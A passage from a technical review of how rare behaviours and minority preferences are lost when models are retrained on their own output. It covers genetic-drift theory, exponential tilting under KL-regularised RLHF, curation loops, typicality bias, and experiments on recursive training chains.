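where H₀ is the starting heterozygosity and k is the number of variants. For the twelve-variant model used earlier, with 50 answers per round, the limits are 33 and 1,456 rounds. Their simulations suggest that the time grows roughly in proportion to n, which puts it nearer the lower limit. Each variant has a probability of being the last one equal to its starting share, so one of the two 45% variants would win in 90% of chains.

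Total collapse depends on discarding older data. Seddik and colleagues found that training on samples from the last few models only delayed it. When each generation drew at random from the original data and all earlier models, only one of 100 chains collapsed within 500 generations, even with ten samples per generation. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) cites similar results from other groups, who found that accumulating data avoids collapse and that drawing a fixed-size sample from the accumulated data leads to slow degradation. Meta's decision to mix in samples from all earlier versions of Llama 2 is consistent with these results.

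Xu and colleagues asked how quickly samples must grow if nobody keeps the old data. They treat the model's estimate as a random walk whose steps get shorter as the sample gets larger. When the task is to estimate an average, round t adds 1/n_t to the variance, where n_t is that round's sample size. With a constant sample size, the total variance grows without limit. It stays finite if n_t grows in proportion to t^(1+s) for any s above zero, which is slightly faster than linear growth. With an exponent of 1.1, a chain that starts with 1,000 samples would need about 12,600 in round ten.

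A biased estimate requires the sample size to grow faster. If the bias shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, the exponent has to exceed 2, which means more than 100,000 samples in round ten of the same chain. If the bias does not shrink at all, no growth in sample size prevents collapse. These conditions apply to chains that never end, but developers have documented five or six rounds, so the chance of loss within about ten rounds is more relevant.

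### Ten rounds at present scales

For a rare variant, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, provide a formula that is simple to use. The probability that the variant has disappeared by round k is at most, and for rare variants close to,

$$e^{-np\,g_k}, \qquad g_1 = 1, \quad g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}$$

Here np is again the expected number of copies in the first sample, and the factor g_k is the chance that a copy in that sample still has descendants in round k. A single copy leaves one copy on average in the next round, but it leaves none 37% of the time. By round 10, the chance of still having descendants, g₁₀, is only about 0.172.

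| Samples per round | Starting share | Expected copies | Lost in round 1 | Lost by round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 10,000 | practically never | practically never |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 300 | 1% | 3 | 5% | 60% |

With a million samples per round, the share of a 1% variant would typically drift by only about 0.03 percentage points over ten rounds. *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (Benati, Londei and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar formula, under which the variant would take about 29,000 rounds to reach an even chance of loss. The paper's law also predicts when the first of a set of variants will be lost. In a simulation with a million samples per round and 100 variants of unequal frequency, the first loss came after about 46 rounds on average. This time is proportional to the sample size, so with 100,000 samples per round it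 would be about five rounds.

But a preference dataset covers many topics, so even a million samples may include very few of any one kind. A particular moral question might get only 300 preferred responses per round. A variant found in 1% of them has a 60% chance of disappearing within ten rounds, while expected heterozygosity falls by only about 3%. To keep the risk of loss below 5%, a variant needs about three expected copies for one round but more than 17 for ten, which at a frequency of 1% requires about 1,740 responses per round.

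Small groups of raters create a different problem. Suppose 20% of the public hold a view and five raters judge every response on the topic. There is a 33% chance that none of the five holds it. If the same five judge all ten rounds, this is also the chance that the view never has a supporter. If the developer recruits five new people each time, at least one round lacks a supporter in 98% of chains, but all ten rounds lack one in only about one chain in 70,000. Each new panel is drawn from the public rather than from the previous panel, so gaps do not accumulate as they do in the Wright–Fisher process. However, a panel without a supporter can push every answer in its round away from the view. The model then undergoes selection against the view because of a chance choice of raters, and generating more answers does not help.

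### How to recognise drift

The theory makes three predictions that researchers can test by running many chains from one starting model.

Under drift, different chains should lose different variants, except those so rare that nearly every chain loses them. Suppose ten variants each start at 1%, and each round uses 300 samples. A typical chain should lose about six of the ten by round ten. The probability that ten chains all lose one particular variant is about 0.6%, so if several variants disappeared from all ten chains, the cause would probably be something other than drift.

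If variants are lost only by chance, a variant's average share should not fall, provided the average includes the chains that lost it. Averaging only the chains that kept it would give about 2.5% in this example, and the variant would wrongly seem to be spreading. Detecting a real fall takes a lot of data. After ten rounds, the standard deviation of the share across chains is about 1.8 percentage points, so an average over ten chains has a standard error of about 0.6 points and could easily miss a fall from 1% to 0.5%. Pooling variants helps if the reward is likely to treat them alike. For all ten rare variants together, the standard error is about 1.7 points, which is small enough to detect a fall from 10% to 5%.

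If variants are lost by chance, larger samples should reduce the losses. With 3,000 samples per round instead of 300, the chance of losing a 1% variant within ten rounds drops from 60% to 0.6%. Larger samples would barely change a decline caused by selection. A drop in losses is weaker evidence of chance on its own, because Xu and colleagues' analysis shows that a consistent bias in the estimates can also shrink as samples grow.

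### What the theory leaves out

The Wright–Fisher process treats the learner as an exact copier, but language models have their own biases, which can move shares in one direction without any reward. Researchers on iterated learning have proved that when every learner in a chain combines the data with the same prior expectations, the data eventually reflects those expectations, whatever it looked like at the start. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested related predictions on two seven-billion-parameter models over ten generations. The text matched form to meaning more systematically at first and then less so, which pure drift would not predict. Part of this change may come from the study's sampling settings, which favoured likely words.

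Even if every chain loses the same variant, the reward may not be the cause. Guo and colleagues compared a filter that kept the best 70% of the text with a control that kept a random 70%. The equivalent control in preference training would be chains in which a coin toss decides which response counts as preferred. If a variant declines with real preferences but not with random ones, the preferences are causing the decline.

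The theory also treats contexts as separate, but a language model uses the same weights for all of them. Examples about one moral question can change its answers to another, in either direction, so it is unclear which examples to count in n. Variants can also survive in the weights without appearing in a sample. This is probably why a pretrained model in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* kept 59% after ten generations of training on its own output, when drift predicted 33%. Gilestro found that networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen and lost variety more slowly than predicted, while an image model concentrated on its most common outputs and lost variety faster.

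The theory's largest omission is preference. With a million samples per round, even a weak preference can matter more than chance. If the reward reduced a 1% variant's share by a hundredth of its value each round, the share would fall by about 0.1 percentage points over ten rounds, three times the typical change from drift.

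## Theory of loss through the reward

Optimising a reward can remove a variant even without bad luck in sampling. How quickly this happens depends on how strongly raters prefer the alternatives, the weight of the KL penalty and, over several rounds, which model the penalty uses as its reference.

### How a round tilts the probabilities

The ideal solution to training with a KL penalty, given earlier without proof, takes only a few steps to derive. For a single prompt, where π(y) is the probability of response y, training maximises

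$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

while the probabilities must add up to 1. The usual derivation, given for example in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), handles this constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

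and solving for π(y) gives

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels when we compare two responses:

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies the old odds by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap. This is called an exponential tilt.

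Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, the reference model gives each answer half the time, and β is 0.1. The Bradley–Terry reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. After one round, A is 57.7 times as likely as B, which is the exponential of the gap divided by β. B therefore falls from 50% of answers to 1.7%, although 40% of raters prefer it.

What happens next depends on the reference model. If the developer keeps the original one, a second round has the same optimum as the first. If the developer makes the new model the reference, the odds grow by another factor of 57.7. A compromise is to use a reference whose log-odds lie halfway between those of the original and latest models:

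| Reference model | B after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, kept throughout | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Halfway between original and latest | 1.7% | 0.23% | 0.08% | 0.03% |
| Latest model, reset every round | 1.7% | 0.03% | 0.0005% | approaches zero |

With resets, t rounds at a given β have the same optimum as one round at β/t. Ten rounds at a cautious β of 1 therefore reduce B as much as one round at a β of 0.1.

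As B becomes rare, raters also stop seeing it. When B's share is 1.7%, only about 3% of random pairs contain both A and B, so 300 new comparisons would include about ten. At 0.03%, there would probably be none. If raters came to like B better, new comparisons would hardly show it. Pooling the old comparisons keeps an estimate of B's reward, but one based on what raters used to think.

The tilt works against behaviours that a minority of raters prefer, whether or not those behaviours were rare to begin with. A rare behaviour that most raters prefer becomes more common. If B starts at 1% and 60% of raters prefer it, it rises to 37% after one round and, with a reset, to 97% after two.

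### From a majority to near-unanimity

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, state the same result in terms of votes. Their Proposition 3.1 concerns two responses, one of which a share p of raters prefers. The optimum for both RLHF and DPO then gives that response a probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\; p^{1/\beta}$$

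This follows from the tilt because the Bradley–Terry reward of each response is the logarithm of its share of the vote, plus a constant. Dividing the logarithm by β raises the vote share to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues put the usual β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises vote shares to a power between 10 and 100. With an 80/20 split and β at 0.1, the model gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. The model's answers match the vote only when β = 1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability.

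The paper also applies the proposition to a choice between two synonyms, and argues that the optimal policy would use one of them nearly every time. This overstates the effect when raters are exactly indifferent, since equal vote shares leave the reference odds unchanged. But a very slight preference is enough when β is small. If 52% of choices favour one word, that word makes up 69% of the output at β = 0.1 and 99.97% at β = 0.01.

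In another of the paper's examples, 60% of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use synthetic methods and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the right answer. The worked example had the same split, and one round of training reduced the minority share to 1.7%. At that rate, the chance that a hundred attempts include at least one with coordinates would be about 82%. After a second round with a reset reference, that chance would fall to 3%.

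Sharpening a vote can help when the minority votes are mistakes. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference dataset they used, and note that much of this disagreement is probably noise. If B receives 40% of the votes and those votes are careless mistakes, pushing B towards zero corrects them. But the optimum is the same if those votes come from people with a settled preference for B.

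Raising β would seem to solve the problem, but it gives more weight to the reference model, which may not reflect anyone's preferences. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, analyse this case. At β = 1, the trained model's share of B, compared only with A, is

$$p(B) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)\,p_{\mathrm{vote}}(B)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)\,p_{\mathrm{vote}}(A) + p_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)\,p_{\mathrm{vote}}(B)}$$

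If 40% of raters prefer B but the reference model produces it only 1% of the time, the trained model produces it 0.67% of the time. As the reference share approaches zero, so does the trained share, regardless of raters' preferences. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme preference collapse. It occurs even if the reward model represents those preferences perfectly, and replacing KL divergence with another measure from the same broad family does not prevent it.

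A model can lose a minority's answer when β is small, because training then exaggerates the majority's preference, or when β is large, because the model then stays close to a reference model that may already neglect that answer. Removing the penalty does not help either, since a model that only maximises reward would give the majority's answer every time, even if the vote were 51 to 49.

Xiao and colleagues looked for preference collapse in Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. For each prompt, they sampled two responses and calculated how the reference model divided probability between them. The shares were mostly close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread.

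They then measured how far the trained models departed from the reward model's preferences, on a scale where zero is a perfect match. For Llama-2-7B, the divergence after standard RLHF rose from 1.53 at β = 0.1 to 2.23 at β = 1, as expected if the reference model causes the mismatch. For OPT-1.3B, it stayed between 1.16 and 1.20. The comparison is imperfect because changing β in these experiments also rescaled the rewards that define a match.

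These checks do not show that a minority view is disappearing. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its words, so it shrinks rapidly with length. Xiao and colleagues suggest this as a likely cause of the extreme shares. If every word had a probability of one half, a response 50 words longer than another would be about 10¹⁵ times less likely, even if both expressed the same opinion. Measuring a view's share would require adding up the probabilities of all the responses that express it, or sampling many responses and counting how many express it.

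### Equal rewards preserve the old ratio

Many tasks give every correct answer the same reward. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) points out that equally rewarded answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model, at any β. If the reference model is 49 times as likely to use a common correct method as a rare one, so is the trained model.

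The rare method's share grows, but by less than the common method's. If the reference model uses the common method 49% of the time, uses the rare one 1% of the time and is otherwise wrong, eliminating the errors raises the common method to 98% and the rare one to 2%. Lowering β removes more of the errors, but the common method remains 49 times as likely as the rare one.

Where rewards do differ, β determines whether the trained model favours the answers with higher reward or those more common in the reference model. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one group of answers had a reward of 0.75 and another, about seven times rarer in the reference model, had a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the two groups should become equally likely at a β of about 0.13, and the trained model switched from the common answers to the higher-reward ones between 0.15 and 0.10. At a β of 0.001, which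 GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, a reward gap of only 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times more likely. Noise in a reward model could easily produce a gap of that size between two equally good answers.

### Updates weighted by a variant's own share

Training would reach the tilted distribution if it ran to completion. Developers usually stop earlier, so how quickly training approaches it also matters, and a rare variant can be surprisingly hard to remove before training is complete.

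Consider the simplest reinforcement learning update, with no KL penalty. The model has a score zᵢ for each variant, and a variant's share pᵢ is e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^z over all variants, a rule called softmax. The average reward is J = Σ pᵢrᵢ. Its slope with respect to one score is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - J) = p_i\,a_i$$

where aᵢ, the advantage, is how much better than average the variant does. Each step changes a variant's score by its advantage times its own share. The reason is simple: the model rarely produces a rare variant, so the reward rarely has the chance to encourage or discourage it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, write the result for two variants as

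$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Now suppose there are only two variants. B has share p, and its reward is Δ below A's. The average reward then lies pΔ below A's, so A's advantage is pΔ and B's is −(1 − p)Δ. Substituting these values gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2\Delta\,p(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -2\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1 and the equation has the approximate solution

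$$p(t) \approx \frac{p_0}{1 + 2\Delta\,p_0\,t}$$

Eventually, B shrinks in proportion to 1/t, so going from 0.1% to 0.01% takes ten times as long as going from 1% to 0.1%. In a chain that repeats the exponential tilt, each tenfold fall takes the same number of rounds.

Rarity slows recovery for the same reason. If raters change their minds and B's reward rises above A's, p grows at a rate proportional to p², so a variant at 0.1% takes about ten times as long to become common as one at 1%. Under repeated tilting, the rarer variant would need only enough extra rounds to raise its odds tenfold. With plain policy gradients, an unpopular behaviour may therefore linger at a low level, and a neglected good one may barely respond to reward. Beam's developers avoided the second problem by adding examples of abstention before they rewarded it.

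Sinha and colleagues argue from their equation that the ratio between outcomes grows exponentially and that collapse is unavoidable. With two variants, however, the ratio eventually grows only in proportion to time, because B's share and A's advantage both shrink towards zero.

Equal rewards do not protect the rare method here if some other outcome does worse. In the earlier case, with a common correct method at 49%, a rare one at 1% and errors at 50%, both methods have the same positive advantage, but the common one receives updates 49 times as large. If we follow the equation until errors fall to 1%, the rare method drops to about 0.2%, whereas the KL-regularised optimum would have raised it to about 2%.

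The paper's claim that the equation also holds with a KL penalty cannot be right if the penalty is included in the objective. Such a penalty pulls the model back towards the reference as it moves away, so the optimum is the tilted distribution. With a weak penalty and early stopping, though, the training path may resemble the unpenalised one.

*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (Ahmadi, Parthasarathi and Cui, 2026) describes a related effect in diffusion language models, which write by gradually filling in masked words. Many sequences of steps can lead to the same final text, and they all earn the same reward. But updates come from sampled sequences, so one that happens to appear more often early in training gets more reinforcement and then appears even more often. This is partly drift, since chance determines which sequence gets ahead, but reinforcement widens the lead in a way that the Wright–Fisher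 process does not.

All these rates assume a separate score for each variant. In a language model, the same weights produce every variant, so an update to a common answer can also make a rare one more or less likely.

### Chains of repeated curation

Filtering can have the same effect as a reward even when nobody runs reinforcement learning. Image services such as Midjourney show users several pictures for each request, and the one that a user picks may end up in the training data of a later model. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model this as a loop:

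1. The current model produces K independent samples.
2. A user picks one, with probability proportional to e^(r), where r is the sample's reward.
3. The next model learns to reproduce the distribution of picked samples exactly.

Each round multiplies the share of sample x by

$$H(x) = K\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{w(x)}{w(x) + w(x_2) + \dots + w(x_K)}\right]$$

where w(x) is e^(r(x)) and x₂ to x_K are the other samples on offer. No sample can gain by more than a factor of K in a round. As K becomes very large, H(x) becomes proportional to e^(r(x)), which is the exponential tilt with β = 1. Since each model builds on the last, t rounds of curation are equivalent to one round of RLHF with β = 1/t.

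If A beats B in 60% of choices and both start at 50%, ten rounds with large K therefore reduce B's share to 1.7%, the same as in the worked example. With K = 2, B would still have 11%. Selection is weaker with few options because often all of them are B.

Some training pipelines reduce B's share faster. If a reward model scores every sample of A above every sample of B, and the developer keeps only the best of ten samples, B enters the training set only when all ten samples show it. Its share would fall from 50% to about 0.1% in one round. In practice, rewards also vary with the quality of the writing, so some samples of B would be kept even when A is among the ten.

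Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^(r) rises in each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. Selection thus reduces the variation that drives it, as the Price equation would suggest. In the limit, only the samples with the highest reward remain. If several share the top reward, they keep their initial proportions relative to one another.

A single reward cannot represent a conflict between the people who build a model and those who use it. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, therefore give the loop two curators. An "Owner" filters what the model learns, and a "Public" then filters what the model produces, which joins the pool of data for later rounds. The paper describes three outcomes:

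- If the two sides have the same favourites, the model converges on them exponentially fast, and everything else disappears.
- If their favourites partly overlap, only the overlap survives. Answers that one side ranks highest and the other does not are lost.
- If they have no favourites in common, the model converges on the Owner's favourites and, among these, on the ones the Public likes best.

Agreement between developers and users therefore does not protect variety. When the two curators conflict, the result depends on how the Public's choices feed back into training. If both filters acted with equal force on every round's data and chose from many samples, they would multiply each answer's share by e^(r_O) and e^(r_P), where r_O and r_P are the Owner's and the Public's rewards for that answer. The order of multiplication does not matter, so the answer with the highest sum of rewards would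 win, even if it was neither curator's first choice. The Owner's power in the theorem comes more from controlling what the model learns than from moving first.

The paper tests its predictions with points on a plane and with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. When the curators in the GPT-2 test preferred different response lengths, the average length settled at around four words. This is weak support for the theorem, because the paper gives the Owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, and only the second range contains the result.

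Falahati and colleagues also prove an impossibility theorem. If the two sides' favourites differ, no curation process of this kind can have all three of these properties: for each side, the answers that only it favours keep a lasting share; the two sides have equal influence; and the outcome does not depend on the starting model. They conclude that designers must choose which property to give up. But their other theorems narrow that choice by showing that the first property never holds, even if a developer gives up equal influence.

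Preserving rare behaviours requires a different mechanism. *Pluralistic Alignment in Recursive Retraining of Generative Models*, a University of Waterloo thesis, reports that repeated retraining can keep a stable mix of behaviours when each round's data is curated using several preferences jointly. One way is to let each group pick its own share of the training set. Suppose a fifth of the picks come from people who favour behaviour B over behaviour A by nine to one, and the rest from people who favour A by the same margin. With very many samples to choose from, B settles at 12.5% of the output, because its supporters still find and pick it when it becomes rare. If the developer instead fitted one reward to everyone's pairwise choices, B would win 26% of comparisons and gradually disappear.

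In this example, B can recover from rarity only if people choose from more than eight samples at a time. When they choose from pairs, supporters of B rarely see it, so it disappears as it would under the pooled reward. Pairwise comparison, the standard format in preference training, therefore removes the advantage that separate picks would give a minority.

### When the assumptions fail

The curation theorems assume that each model fits its training distribution exactly, that rewards never change, and that the chain has no ongoing supply of outside data. Relaxing each assumption changes the outcome differently.

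Without exact fitting, a variant can disappear completely, because a finite sample can miss a variant that the tilt has only made rare. After two rounds with a reset reference, B had a share of 0.03%, so a training set of 300 answers would have a 91% chance of containing no example of it. In such a case, selection causes most of the decline in the variant's share, and drift eliminates what remains.

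A model may also be unable to represent the ideal distribution, however much data it has. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why a small β then favours narrow models. Suppose training can reach only two models. A broad one gives valid answers 95% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1 from the reference, while a narrow one gives valid answers 99% of the time and has a divergence of 5. The narrow model scores higher when β is below 0.01. A broad model that was always valid would score higher than either, if training could reach it. Stopping early counteracts the narrowing because training ends before the model reaches the optimum.

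Rewards may change because people get used to what models write. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends Ferbach and colleagues' loop by moving users' preferences part of the way towards the model's average output after each round. The starting point then determines which variant becomes the sole survivor, and it can be any variant that differs from all the others in ways users care about.

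Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in and say that even a slight advantage can produce it, but their convergence proof covers only cases where the eventual winner already has more than 75% of the output and users' preferences are already close to it. If lock-in happens, it is worse than the other kinds of loss because the minority preference fades among people as well as in the model. New raters who had been using the same model would not bring it back.

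Outside data changes the picture most. If a fraction η of each training set is curated model output and the rest comes from a fixed reference source, the share of a variant follows

$$p_{t+1} = (1-\eta)\,p_{\mathrm{ref}} + \eta\,p_t\,H$$

The first term is a floor that curation cannot remove. For example, if a variant has a 1% share in the reference source and loses 60% of pairwise choices, then with 10% reference data its share can never fall below 0.1%, and it settles at about 0.36%. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^(r) still ends up higher than in the reference data, so the floor does not cancel the benefit of curation.

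Wei and colleagues show that, with enough reference data, even the version with changing preferences has the same outcome from any starting point. However, the bounds in their sensitivity lemma guarantee this only if reference data makes up more than five sixths of the training set, even when selection is extremely weak. At a moderate strength of selection, the required share is over 99%. These are worst-case bounds, and much less may be enough in practice. But *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found in experiments with images that a limited amount of real data did not offset malicious curation.

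The floor also protects only what the reference source contains. A fixed dataset not filtered by reward can preserve a rare behaviour indefinitely, but an earlier preference-trained model used as the reference passes on its own omissions.

### Typicality bias

A variant can also be at a disadvantage when nobody objects to what it says, because raters tend to prefer text that reads as familiar, even when an unusual alternative is just as good. This tendency is called typicality bias. Falahati and colleagues mention a related criticism, that Bradley–Terry reward models tend to favour very probable outputs over diverse ones.

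To see what such a bias would do, suppose the reward is a response's quality q(y) plus a bonus for familiarity, α log π_ref(y), where the reference model's probability stands in for how familiar the text is. Substituting this into the tilted optimum gives

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(y)/\beta}$$

If there is no bias, training preserves the ratio between the probabilities of two equally good answers, but when α equals β, one round of training squares that ratio. An answer that starts at 1%, against 99% for an equally good alternative, then falls to 0.01% in one round.

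The bias does not have to be large to cause this fall. With α and β both at 0.1, about 61% of raters would choose the familiar answer over the equally good rare one. A developer could easily mistake that for a real difference in quality. To distinguish bias from a quality difference, the developer would need comparisons between answers whose quality has been independently verified, such as two correct solutions to the same problem.

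Typicality bias would look like any other selection in repeated runs, because the same rare forms would decline each time. But recruiting a more representative panel would not help if all its groups shared the bias. Dialect, unusual argument structures and uncommon but valid methods would be at risk even if raters had nothing against them.

How quickly a rare answer disappears over several rounds depends largely on where raters get their sense of what is familiar. If it comes from ordinary human writing and stays the same, each round with a reset reference multiplies the odds against the rare answer by 99, leaving it at about one in a million after two rounds. If raters instead get used to the latest model's style, the second round squares the odds again, and the answer falls to about one in a hundred million.

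## Experiments on chains of models trained on model output

Researchers can test these theories on chains of models, each trained on text or images that the previous one produced. Most of the chains so far use small models and have no raters. They test drift well because the rare items can be counted in every generation. Some also test a crude form of selection by filtering the text between generations.

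### Replacing earlier text or keeping it

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made the problem widely known. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They then had it continue short passages from those articles and trained the next model on the continuations. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a text lower probability. On human text, perplexity started at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points over nine generations. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance fell only slightly.

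Later models in the chain wrote more of the sequences that the first model had rated probable, along with some that it would practically never have written. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The experiment was not a clean test of drift because the models wrote with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of sampling at random. This put rare continuations at a disadvantage in every generation.

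In that experiment, each generation's text replaced the text before it. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement with accumulation, which adds new text to everything written earlier. They trained small models from scratch on short children's stories originally written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For a model with 9 million parameters, the loss (average prediction error) on unseen stories was 1.82 in the first generation. By the fourth, it had risen to 2.39 with replacement but fallen to 1.74 with accumulation. With replacement and an equally large set of purely synthetic stories, the loss was 2.18, so the larger training set explains only part of the difference.

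They also proved a version of this result for linear regression. When each generation's data replaces the previous data, every generation adds the same amount of squared error, so the tenth model has ten times the error of the first. When the data accumulates, generation i supplies only 1/i of it, so its noise adds 1/i² of the first model's squared error. The total is about 1.5 times the first model's error after ten generations and never exceeds 1.65 times. If each generation instead trains on an equally large but purely synthetic set, the error is 2.9 times the first model's after ten generations and keeps growing.

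Average loss mostly reflects common words, so it is a poor measure of performance on rare items. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also ran a more informative experiment on pictures of faces. With replacement, the chain ended up generating a single face. With accumulation, it still generated both men and women but seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories. The same model could still reproduce glasses accurately when given a photograph of someone wearing them, so in the terms used earlier, glasses were absent from ordinary samples but available on request.

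*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a language model with 125 million parameters. The variety of its phrases fell almost to zero when it trained only on its own text, but levelled off when some real text remained in the training data.

### Rare words disappear as drift predicts

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, by Nam Le, is the closest test of drift. Le used trigram models, which predict the next word mainly from the previous two and are simple enough for every word to be counted. One set of chains started from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and another from Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Le ran each chain for 12 generations with five random seeds, training every generation on 30,000 words and punctuation marks. A word counted as rare if it was not among the book's 1,000 most common.

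Le predicted the losses by running the Wright–Fisher process on the word counts, without a language model or any adjustable parameters. The predicted share of rare words remaining was within 0.03 of the observed share in every generation, for both books and for every mixture of model-written and fresh human text.

| Training text in each generation | Rare words left, Darwin | Rare words left, Melville | Growth in perplexity, Darwin |
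|---|---|---|---|
| Model text only | 20% | 18% | 7.7 times |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 47% | 2.8 times |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 73% | 1.6 times |
| Random half of the model text | 20% | 18% | 7.7 times |
| Half rated likeliest by the model itself | 24% | 21% | 7.9 times |
| Half rated likeliest by a model of human text | 2% | 1% | 11.2 times |
| Half with most word sequences in common with human text | 3% | 2% | 107.5 times |
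| Half chosen to favour rare words | 56% | 44% | 12.3 times |

Suresh and colleagues' formula gives a rough check on the first row. Under the formula, a word that appears once in the first training set has about a 14% chance of surviving twelve generations of copying, and a word that appears five times about a 52% chance. Since most rare words in a book appear only a few times, an average of 20% is plausible.

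Fresh text helped the chain keep more rare words than each fresh sample contained. On Darwin, the fresh tenth of a training set contained only 15% of the rare words, but the chain kept 49%. Each generation received different fresh sentences, and many of the words in them lasted several generations before disappearing.

Le also found no loss of rare words in chains that kept all past text. This result was guaranteed, because the measure counts words in the training set, which always included the original text. It doesn't show that the models still used those words.

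### Filters that favour likely text

The last five rows of the table test the effect of selection. In these chains, the model generated twice as much text as needed and a filter kept half, so the training set stayed the same size. Keeping a random half made no difference to the loss of rare words. Any further loss under another filter must therefore come from which text that filter keeps.

The most damaging filters compared the model's text with human writing. One scored each sentence with a second model, trained on human sentences that came from the same book but were never used in the chain. Such a model usually gives a low probability to a sentence containing a rare word, however well written the sentence is. The filter applied the same standard every time, and after 12 generations only 2% of Darwin's rare words were left, a tenth of what remained under drift alone. The typicality bias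 described earlier would work in the same way, with raters in place of the filter.

Filtering by the model's own probabilities hardly affected the trigram chains but badly harmed OPT-125m. After ten generations, the OPT chain had kept 5% of its rare words, compared with 57% with a random filter, and its output had 267 distinct three-word sequences per 1,000 words, compared with 940. Le attributes the difference between the two kinds of model to how sharply the transformer's probabilities separate one passage from another.

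A filter that favoured rare words preserved 56% of them for Darwin and 44% for Melville, but perplexity on human text rose faster than with no filter. The filter had also kept the mistakes around those words. A reward for rarity alone would have the same problem in preference training, since it would favour uncommon errors as well as uncommon views.

None of these filters selected text by quality. Le did not test filters that keep the outputs a reward model scores highly, and relied on other researchers' work for the claim that such filters also reduce variety.

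### Networks that smooth and networks that sharpen

Trigram models copy word frequencies almost exactly, but neural networks do not. Gilestro's sequence generators, one recurrent and one feedforward, smoothed the distribution by giving some probability to unseen items, and they lost variety more slowly than expected from drift. His image model, an autoencoder that compresses pictures and redraws them, sharpened the distribution and lost variety faster than expected.

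In simulation, adding one setting to the Wright–Fisher process reproduced either departure. A small rate of mutation towards items already plausible under the model produced smoothing, and a temperature that raises the share of common items at the expense of rare ones produced sharpening.

The autoencoder drew thirty kinds of handwritten digits, with ten numerals in each of three stroke thicknesses. Without real data, the thirty kinds fell to one within fifteen generations. When real digits made up about 10% of each training set, all thirty survived. Chance alone could hardly have caused such a fast collapse. Under pure drift, going from many variants to one takes up to about twice as many generations as there are examples in each training set, so fifteen generations would imply a set of roughly eight pictures. Most of the loss must have come from the network's sharpening, which is closer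 to selection than to drift even though nobody chose between the pictures.

Language models can sharpen too, depending on how developers sample from them. Gerstgrasser and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.3, which makes likely words even more likely. When each generation's data replaced the earlier data, the loss by the tenth generation was 9.85 at the lower temperature and 2.91 at the higher one. When the data accumulated instead, the loss was still about 1.75 in the fourth generation at either temperature.

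Because smoothing keeps a little probability on every variant, a network may appear to have lost none even when their proportions are badly wrong. In Gilestro's recurrent network, the number of surviving variants did not rise consistently as the share of real data increased. He therefore measured the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model's, which grows when the model gives too little probability to something that really occurs.

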